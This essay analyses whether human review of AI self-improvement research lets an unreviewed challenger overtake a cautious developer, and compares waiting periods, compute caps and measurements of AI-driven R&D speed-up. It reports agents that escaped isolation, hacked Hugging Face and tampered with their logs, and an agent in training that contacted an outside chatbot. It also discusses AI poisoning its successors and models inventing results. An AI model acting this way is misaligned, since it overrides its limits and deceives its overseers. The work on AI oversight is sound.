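# Human Review of Self-Improving AI Research as a Handicap Against an Unrestrained AI Challenger

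## Why human review of AI research could cost a cautious developer its lead

Recursive self-improvement is research in which AI systems produce more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. The large AI companies already work this way in part. AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write most of the code at these companies. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

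People still decide which ideas deserve a large experiment, when to train a new model, and what that model may do. A cautious developer can formalize this role through human review, which means any rule that makes the next step of the research wait until people have examined the last one. There are serious reasons to want such a rule. Chan and colleagues warn that an AI system with aims its developers never intended could "poison" the successors it helps to build, and that people who do less and less of the research may lose the expertise to notice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

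Human review takes time, and a rival may skip it. That rival could be an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, or a company or state unwilling to wait. The worry is that it could start well behind a careful developer and still overtake it.

### One round of the research loop

Suppose an AI agent reads through old experiments and proposes a new filter for training data that removes near-duplicate web pages and gives more weight to worked solutions. It writes the code, trains perhaps a dozen small models on the old data and a dozen on the new, and compares their scores. If the models trained on the new data score higher, somebody (today a person, later perhaps the agent) decides to use the filter in a full-size training run. The resulting model then takes over its predecessor's job. It is a slightly better researcher, so in the next round of this research loop its proposal should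 be better or come sooner.

The steps differ greatly in length. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that training a leading new model takes about three months, and they treat this as the main time lag in the loop. Adjustments after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, take much less time, and putting the model to work takes almost none. Better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, a term they use broadly for the data, algorithms, code and working processes of AI research.

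Humans can review AI research at any stage of a round. They might read the code, approve the big training run, or test the finished model before it contributes to the next round. One simple form of review is a waiting period, a fixed time during which a new model may not do research on more capable models. But the work to review can grow much faster than the number of reviewers. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

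Recursive self-improvement will arrive gradually. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls it a broad spectrum. At the mundane end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematical operations their chips perform and to write code for filtering data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, and that successor would build the next, with no person intervening or understanding what happened. Amodei thinks that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

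Human review slows research proportionally more as AI does more of the work. If a round of research takes twelve weeks, mostly because people are doing the work, two weeks of checking lengthen it by a sixth. If AI shortens the same round to two weeks, the same checking doubles its length.

### How to measure a lead

Researchers usually measure the distance between two developers in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for software efficiency. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, and it rises with better algorithms, data and training methods. Suppose last year's best model took 100 units of computing to train. This year the developer uses 200 units, and its software is five times as efficient, so the new run is equivalent to 1,000 of last year's units. Effective compute has grown tenfold, or one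 order of magnitude, and the extra chips account for only a doubling.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced one jump in capability like that between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. A developer that couldn't get more chips would need the whole increase to come from software, which would mean doubling its efficiency about ten times.

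### The argument

Call the developer that is ahead and keeps human review, together with its aligned AI (AI that pursues what its developers intend), the incumbent. Call whoever runs the research loop with no review the challenger. The argument then goes:

1. The incumbent gets there first. It has a head start, and more chips and money than any unaligned AI that appears later.
2. A side with a head start and more resources can ordinarily contain a weaker one, so early aligned AI should be able to contain later unaligned AI.
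3. The incumbent accepts human review, so in every round its AI spends some time waiting for people.
4. The challenger accepts none, so it does not wait.
5. Gains from self-improvement compound: a better model makes the next improvement bigger or quicker.
6. Given enough time, therefore, the challenger may overtake the incumbent, and containment fails.

The outcome depends heavily on the details, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each round of research doubles effective compute and takes three months without human review or four months with it. The incumbent, which uses review, starts with ten times the challenger's effective compute, a lead of about 3.3 doublings. The challenger makes four doublings a year to the incumbent's three, so it catches up after about 40 months. By then the incumbent's effective compute has grown a thousandfold, and it has had more than three years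 to find the challenger and shut it down.

If review adds six months to each round instead of one, the challenger draws level in 15 months. If review adds one month but a chip shortage stretches the challenger's rounds to five months, the challenger falls further behind every year. So a challenger that skips review wins only if its rounds are shorter than the incumbent's rounds with review included, and stay shorter for long enough.

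The compounding is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow it: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes, especially long training runs, take time. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed, but read it as suggesting that AI-driven research could overcome all four.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. They use a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who separates weak self-improvement, where a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, where it gets better at improving. They find that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind, and that most existing self-improvement loops stop yielding gains after a few iterations. However, much of that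 evidence concerns models that revise their own answers with no outside check, whereas an AI company can test whether a proposed change improves its experimental models. If the gains do fade even so, review does the incumbent rather little harm, because it reaches the same plateau as the challenger some months later.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea of a runaway loop is as old as the field. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Turing's former colleague, the mathematician I. J. Good, explained how this could happen. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such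 a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine "is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His argument concerns humanity and its machines and does not consider a race between two lines of machines.

The race comes from a later debate about whether well-behaved AI could compete. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) borrows an idea from game theory. In some symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. Christiano's assumption is that, similarly, whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could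 do something analogous and gain about as much. If the assumption holds and people with aligned AI begin with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence. Much of the post discusses ways the assumption might fail.

Human review seems to be one way a cautious developer could lose its lead. A challenger can hand the next round of research to its newest model without pausing for review, a strategy the incumbent has forbidden itself to copy.

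Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, made a related objection in the comments, arguing that deference and competitiveness are fundamentally in tension. On this view, an AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, so it will do worse than an AI that pursues its goals with full skill, especially when unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that the preferences he had in mind were more like a request to acquire flexible influence and leave the user in control of it, rather than a narrow instruction such as starting a car company. In carrying out that request, he argued, the AI could use everything an unaligned AI knows about which resources are useful. This is a fair answer about what a deferential AI would aim at, but it doesn't address the delay from human review. If a person has to understand and approve each step, the AI has to wait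 for them even if it understands what they want.

(A different objection concerns values. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has asked whether good values might lose in the long run to "locust-like" ones that seek growth and power for their own sake. That handicap would remain even if review took no time.)

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that well-behaved AGIs, even if they were numerous and arrived early, would be enough to stop a dangerous one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Byrnes argues that destroying is often easier than protecting, and that the people in charge of the well-behaved systems would hesitate to give them much autonomy or let them break laws and norms. An out-of-control system would not be restrained in these ways.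 *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the humans who control a defensive AI are liable for what it does, so in effect it could not operate outside the law.

Byrnes describes a broader handicap, which covers everything the defender's AI is not allowed to do in the world, whereas human review of research slows only the development of the next model. An incumbent could suffer from either handicap alone, and the effects of the two can add up.

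### Two kinds of challenger

An escaped AI and a reckless developer would both skip review, but they would start from different places.

The escaped AI may start out nearly as capable as the leading models. If it gets away with a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it is as capable on its first day as the model its developer was running. But it would have to rent, steal or hack its way to chips, and keep its use of them hidden. An escape is no longer far-fetched. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. These actions still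 fall short of running a research loop, which takes a great many chips for months.

The reckless developer, by contrast, owns data centers, buys chips openly and employs people who know how to train large models, so it can start self-improving research at once. But it starts from its own best model, which is behind the incumbent's unless it has stolen a better one. A rival state's developers are the usual example, though a rival that keeps human review is not a challenger in this sense.

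Amodei opposes a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but still wants to slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, responds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, a careful American developer could not rely on its lead alone to slow down that much, and would also need an agreement with China.

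### What a judge of the argument has to estimate

Whether human review would make a cautious developer lose its lead depends partly on how fast AI-assisted research is moving now. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic's models recently gained in one year what used to take two. It also depends on how fast the self-improvement loop would run without review, which depends on whether the gains compound. TheSAME delay from review matters more if the loop is fast, because more progress is missed in a month of checking. The challenger's supply of chips matters too, both for experiments and training and for running its AI researchers.

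The last quantity is the size of the lead on the day the challenger starts. It matters whether this is measured in time or in effective compute, because the same number of months gives a larger compute advantage when growth is faster. A six-month lead gives about a threefold advantage if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a tenfold advantage if it grows a hundredfold a year.

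## Choosing what human review must hold back

A developer that wants people to check AI research has to choose which step must wait for them. Work that doesn't have to wait continues at full speed, so this choice largely determines how much a challenger gains by not requiring review.

### Five kinds of rule

The strictest rule requires a person to approve every experiment and code change. When an agent asks to run a test, that work stops until a researcher agrees, while other agents continue until they need approval too. If 10,000 agents each make one request an hour and a person needs five minutes to judge each request, the developer would need more than 800 people reviewing at every hour of the day. OpenAI has already put 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*.

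Companies leave most of this step-by-step checking to software. OpenAI generally requires staff who use Codex, its coding agent, to run a program that checks the agent's actions and sends any that look risky back to the user. People step in when there is an alarm, and even then stopping the work can take hours. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes after that, but the work did not stop until two and a half hours later.

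A developer can also ask for approval less often, at each large training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (Frontier models are the most advanced ones, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.) Amodei's proposed law would similarly require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using it internally, and the government could block either step. Small experiments would continue in the meantime.

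The next kind of rule lets training finish but requires a review before staff can use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research it stays in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet connection. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before then, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves, and checks how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation,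 and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

This review has two weaknesses as a way to slow the research loop. First, it restricts where a model may work more than what it may work on. Staff can use the model inside the sandbox during the research stage, and it could presumably run experiments for its successor there. Second, the review has no minimum length, so a developer in a hurry could finish it in days.

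Reviewing a model only before its public release would hardly slow the loop. Companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues; Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, warns against holding back releases without also holding back development and internal use. Anthropic has recently paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but its own researchers can still use them.

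A waiting period fixes in advance how long a new model must stay out of research on its successors. Nearly everything else continues, including research with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the previous model is "only slightly behind". Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control.

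Under a capability freeze, no model above a set capability level may do AI research, regardless of when the developer trained it. The developer can still build and sell stronger models, while people and weaker models carry on the research. Someone has to measure the models' capability and decide when, if ever, to raise the level. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, have proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Those limits would be broader than a capability freeze because they would apply whatever work the systems do.

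Lastly, a compute cap limits the share of a developer's computing power that goes into more capable models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company whose share falls from 66% to 20%, with 51% going to serve customers. The company still decides which experiments to run and may use its newest model to run them. Because no step has to wait for a person, a cap isn't strictly human review, but it gives reviewers less to keep up with.

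*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, suggests a much harsher version. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Raising the customers' share to 100% would turn the cap into a complete pause, which the paper includes as a stopgap option.

These five kinds of rule run roughly from close inspection to none, but this order doesn't always match how much they slow research. A freeze at today's level could slow it far more than a two-week wait. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean judge caps about as good as waits and freezes, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine a cap, which has an immediate effect, with a wait or a freeze, which has more effect in the long run.

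### The waiting periods on offer

Most of the recent argument has been about waiting periods. Amodei wants an initial legal wait of 60 to 90 days, but his own company, Anthropic, has adopted 14 days as a trial. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial covers any model that advances the frontier. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) takes the 14-day wait as a sign of the competitive pressure on AI companies. Amodei defends it by saying that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

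Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes in more detail how such a delay would work. The developer would save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training, and file a hash of each with an outside auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the exact weights, so any change to the model produces a different one. No checkpoint could do internal work other than safety testing until its wait was over. Wang expects the wait to lengthen over time, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as ones that appear only on very long tasks or when many copies work together.

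In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that a model be available to the public for 90 days before it helps build its successor.

| Rule | Length | Clock starts | Models covered | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | After training | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | A government agency, which could lengthen the wait |
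| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | After training | Any model that advances the frontier | Anthropic |
| Wang's proposal | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | When the auditor receives the fingerprint | Any model family substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait | A legislative body and an auditor |
| Lifland and colleagues' proposal | About nine months | When training finishes | Every model used for AI research | Government, with outside auditors |
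| Patel's amendment | At least 90 days | On public release | Every model used to build its successor | Government, for the whole industry |

Under the nine-month rule, only models that finished training by about March 2026 could be used for AI research in December 2026. Lifland and colleagues see the rule as a capability limit that rises over time, since each new model eventually qualifies, but only long after a better one exists. They want this gap partly because it delays the point at which the AI doing the research could sabotage it or shape the next model to serve its own aims.

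### One model's wait, day by day

Imagine a developer whose best approved model is A. The developer is training a successor, B, under Wang's rule with a 60-day wait.

On day 0 the developer saves a partly trained checkpoint of B. Tests show that it is already substantially more capable than A, so the rule now covers the whole B family. The developer sends the auditor a fingerprint, and the 60 days begin. Staff may test this checkpoint for safety but may not ask it to design experiments, write code or answer their email. A continues to do this work. B's training also continues, because Wang doesn't count further training as internal use.

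Training finishes on day 20. The finished B has different weights from the early checkpoint, so it needs its own fingerprint and its own wait, which lasts until day 80. Testers discover on day 35 that B sometimes invents results when an experiment goes badly. The developer retrains it and files the corrected version on day 45, which may start work on day 105.

Meanwhile, the early checkpoint becomes available on day 60 and the faulty finished version on day 80. The waiting period alone would not stop the developer from using either, because it gives people time to find a fault but doesn't require anyone to act on it. It therefore works best alongside a review that can end in refusal, like OpenAI's.

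With a 14-day wait after training, like Anthropic's, the finished B could have started work as a researcher on day 34, one day before the testers noticed that it invents results. Anthropic's rule covers only research aimed at improving future models, so it would also have let B answer email from the start. A challenger would have put the faulty B to work on day 20 and gotten 85 more days of research from it than the careful developer got from the corrected version, but some of the results would have been false.

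### When the clock starts

Wang mentions three possible starting points for the wait: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the model that the developer eventually uses. An early start is easy to exploit. A developer could file a half-trained checkpoint, train for another 60 days while testers examined that weaker version, and start using a much stronger model as soon as training finished.

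Starting the wait late discourages repairs. If every change to the weights restarts the clock, correcting B delays the developer by 25 days, and a company in a close race may decide to leave the fault uncorrected. A late start can also delay testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on final checkpoints could not have caught the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer could test from the beginning and still count the wait from the end, but it would bear the burden of both.

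Patel counts the days from public release because he thinks a company that doesn't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it to build the next one. Releasing the model would also let outsiders see how far the technology has come. Brinton's simpler proposal, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, sets no number of days and would let companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research.

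For a developer worried about a challenger, the drawback of this version is that everyone else gets the model before the developer's own researchers may use it. Patel suggests that released models could refuse requests for frontier AI research. But a challenger that got around the refusals could use the incumbent's best public model for research 90 days before the incumbent could. Any wait that restricts only a company's own staff while it sells the model to others carries a milder form of the same risk. Lifland and Dean therefore distinguish internal waits from "uniform" ones, which also cover outside use.

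### Whether training may continue

Wang would let training continue during the wait, for two reasons. If developers had to stop work whenever they saved a checkpoint for testing, they would save fewer checkpoints, and testers would see less. People would also keep finding better training methods during a halt, and the next model after the halt would use them all at once, producing a larger jump.

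Anthropic recently tried the opposite on a small scale, delaying training while research into better methods continued. It put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their security and alignment. Lifland thinks this delays dangerous capabilities by less than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept it up, which supports Wang's view that stopping training achieves little while research continues.

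The rule still has a loophole, because B may take part in its own further training even though it may not generate training data for its successor. A developer could therefore keep improving B for a year instead of starting on a model C, and B would help improve itself throughout a single training run. Under Wang's rule, each improved checkpoint would have to wait before doing other work, but not before producing the next checkpoint. A model can also do harm during training, before anyone uses it. The agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September was working on a training task. OpenAI keeps models in training offline and monitors them for this reason, and these precautions would still be needed with a waiting period.

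### What counts as a new model

No developer could sensibly wait 60 days after every trivial adjustment, so Amodei's clause and Anthropic's trial apply only to significant advances. This gives developers a reason to advance in small steps. Suppose the rule covers any model that scores at least 10% better than its predecessor on a test of research ability, and a developer releases monthly updates that each score 5% better than the last. The developer never has to wait, yet after a year the model scores about 80% higher.

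Wang's definition prevents this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, rather than with the last update. After a second 5% update, the new model would be just over 10% better than that earlier model, so the wait would apply. A developer that wrongly declared a model exempt would face a penalty. But the definition depends on measuring capability well, and a test with a margin of error of a few points can't reliably distinguish an 8% improvement from a 12% one. Fingerprints also have a limitation, because they identify only the weights, and a developer can get more research out of the same weights by giving the model better tools or running thousands of copies as a team.

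Alternatively, the rule could cover every improvement, however small. The waits would overlap, so a developer that filed an update every week would still have a new one available every week, 60 days late. Its researchers would always be working with a 60-day-old model. Lifland assumes this version when estimating what Amodei's proposal would achieve, and calls the assumption generous. The actual clause would let smaller improvements through, so its effect is likely to be weaker than the estimate.

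### Whether safety work is exempt

Wang's rule lets staff use a waiting model only to test it for safety. Amodei's wording is looser and forbids only the use of the model to make future models more capable, so B could still help with alignment research. One purpose of slowing down is to let that research catch up, so it would be odd to deny researchers the best available tool.

Safety research often makes models more capable. Suppose B develops a method for catching models that invent experimental results. The method makes the next model more honest, but it also removes false results from the training data, which makes that model a better researcher. Under a loose exemption, a developer in a hurry could describe a good deal of ordinary research as safety research.

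Dean and Larsen face the same problem in deciding what a compute cap should cover. They count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. A waiting period with that definition would be hard to evade, but it would stop B from working on the honesty method. Lifland and colleagues would instead make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the computing they set aside for safety. A company would then have little reason to pass off a valuable discovery as safety work, because its competitors would read about it. But a challenger could also read about the discovery and use it without waiting.

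Wang allows one other exception, for emergencies. If a harmful model is already doing damage, the auditor may release one named checkpoint early to deal with that incident, and the body that sets the rules then confirms or revokes the decision. This would let an incumbent answer a challenger's attack with its newest model, but not keep up with a challenger that was quietly doing research.

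## Measuring how fast AI speeds up AI research today

Human review slows research proportionally more as AI takes over the work. The slowdown from any of these rules therefore depends on how much of the research AI already does and how much faster AI has made it.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any change came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluation group's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

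The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR found that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate, made without Anthropic's latest internal models, was about 1.7.

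If the index rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, then doubling the index's pace raises yearly growth in effective compute from tenfold to hundredfold. A lead of a given number of months is then worth much more.

The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

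METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Such factors can have large effects. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier industry-wide acceleration of 90% in April 2024, roughly when models trained to reason at length before answering arrived. AI agents did little research then, so a near-doubling of the pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused it.

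Readers can't check METR's reasons for the 80% because Anthropic removed them. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the private case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organizations remain quite uncertain about it.

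The measure also covers only tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them reflects ability in messier work. Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many of the tests, which makes further gains hard to see. METR gives no separate figures for the stages of training. It had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway.

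Anthropic's safety policy also uses a doubling as its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic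 said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

### What agents finish without help

A company could double its research pace with AI that only assists people, and METR thinks this is mostly what has happened. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

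Anthropic has tried to measure directly how research work is divided between its staff and AI. It sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One copy of Claude studied how staff carry out each kind of task, and another graded AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, meaning it needed only high-level supervision. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Since Claude graded itself, an outside check of the ratings would be useful.

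OpenAI tracks how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rate for four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better models.

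Success rates vary widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Watching a run for trouble is tedious, and a mistake usually shows up quickly. Inference code has to work with a large existing system and run fast on particular chips, which may be why agents do worse at it.

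OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, found that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. High-level planning, which OpenAI still leaves mostly to people, made up a tiny share of what agents wrote.

This division may not last, because AI is getting better at research judgment. In April, Anthropic described its speed-up as concentrated in engineering rather than judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgment separately by having models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three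 months since December 2025.

TasteVal gives the model its task, though, so it doesn't test what may be a research director's hardest decision, which is choosing the task that should get the chips. OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' judgment. In the interviews The Rundown AI describes, they credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

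### Why the companies' findings differ

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion from METR's. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organizational investment.

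Part of the disagreement comes from what each company counts. Google's 88% is a share of code changes, while Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would spend on them. Anthropic's index treats Claude as leading when a person gives it a broad instruction and then supervises, but Google might count that person as steering. Even under Anthropic's definition, which is more generous to Claude, people led, or shared equally in, 74% of the work, so daily work at the two companies could differ less than their headline figures do.

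OpenAI's 46% differs from the other measures because it covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers never give agents inference code, the success rate can be high while inference work stays slow. The figure also doesn't measure whether the finished tasks mattered to the next model.

One company's capability index sped up and the other's did not, and definitions can't explain the difference. Anthropic may have gotten more out of its agents, or one of the two companies may be misreading a noisy trend. A single model above the trend line is weak evidence, and a company that buys many more chips in the same year can't easily tell whether the chips or the agents caused the speedup. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic because it saw the internal figures. Google DeepMind's position may also be changing. In an interview that The News International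 published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

By October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. Nobody at OpenAI thinks research is going close to eleven times faster. The main reason is that the parts of a job that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go, a rule known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law.

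A project might take five weeks of coding and five weeks of other work, such as choosing the question, waiting for experiments and arguing about the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the coding takes about four and a half days and the whole project takes 5.6 weeks instead of ten, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still need five weeks, so its speed could at most double.

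If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

| Speed-up of the work AI does | Overall, if half the work stays slow | Overall, if a tenth stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 8 times | 1.78 | 4.71 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 9.17 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 |

Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked how much more research each contributor was getting done, assuming that a researcher used to spend half the day coding and that AI helped only with coding.

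Amdahl's law would give a speedup below two, but Kwa points out that under that limit, the amount of code could not have grown eightfold. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of thought, a researcher freed from coding could at most double the thinking, and would have no use for more than twice the code. Since people wrote far more than that, code must be able to replace some of the other work. For instance, a researcher might test five versions of an idea instead of spending a day working out which is best.

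Kwa therefore uses the Cobb-Douglas formula from economics, which lets one input partly make up for another. It raises each input to a power equal to its share of the working day and multiplies the results. If coding takes half the day, eight times as much code gives 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research.

That estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 when Kwa varies how well code can substitute for the rest of the job. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less of the day coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they would code for most of the day, and a fivefold hourly gain is enough. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code much more than important code.

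This estimate is weak because it assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, though that number is very uncertain. Correcting for it would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4 times and the research gain to about 2 times. Some of the new code is also of little use. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who now build web viewers and project diagrams they would never have written by hand. One reader told Kwa that AI lets their company test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 times, and adds that others at METR disagree with the approach.

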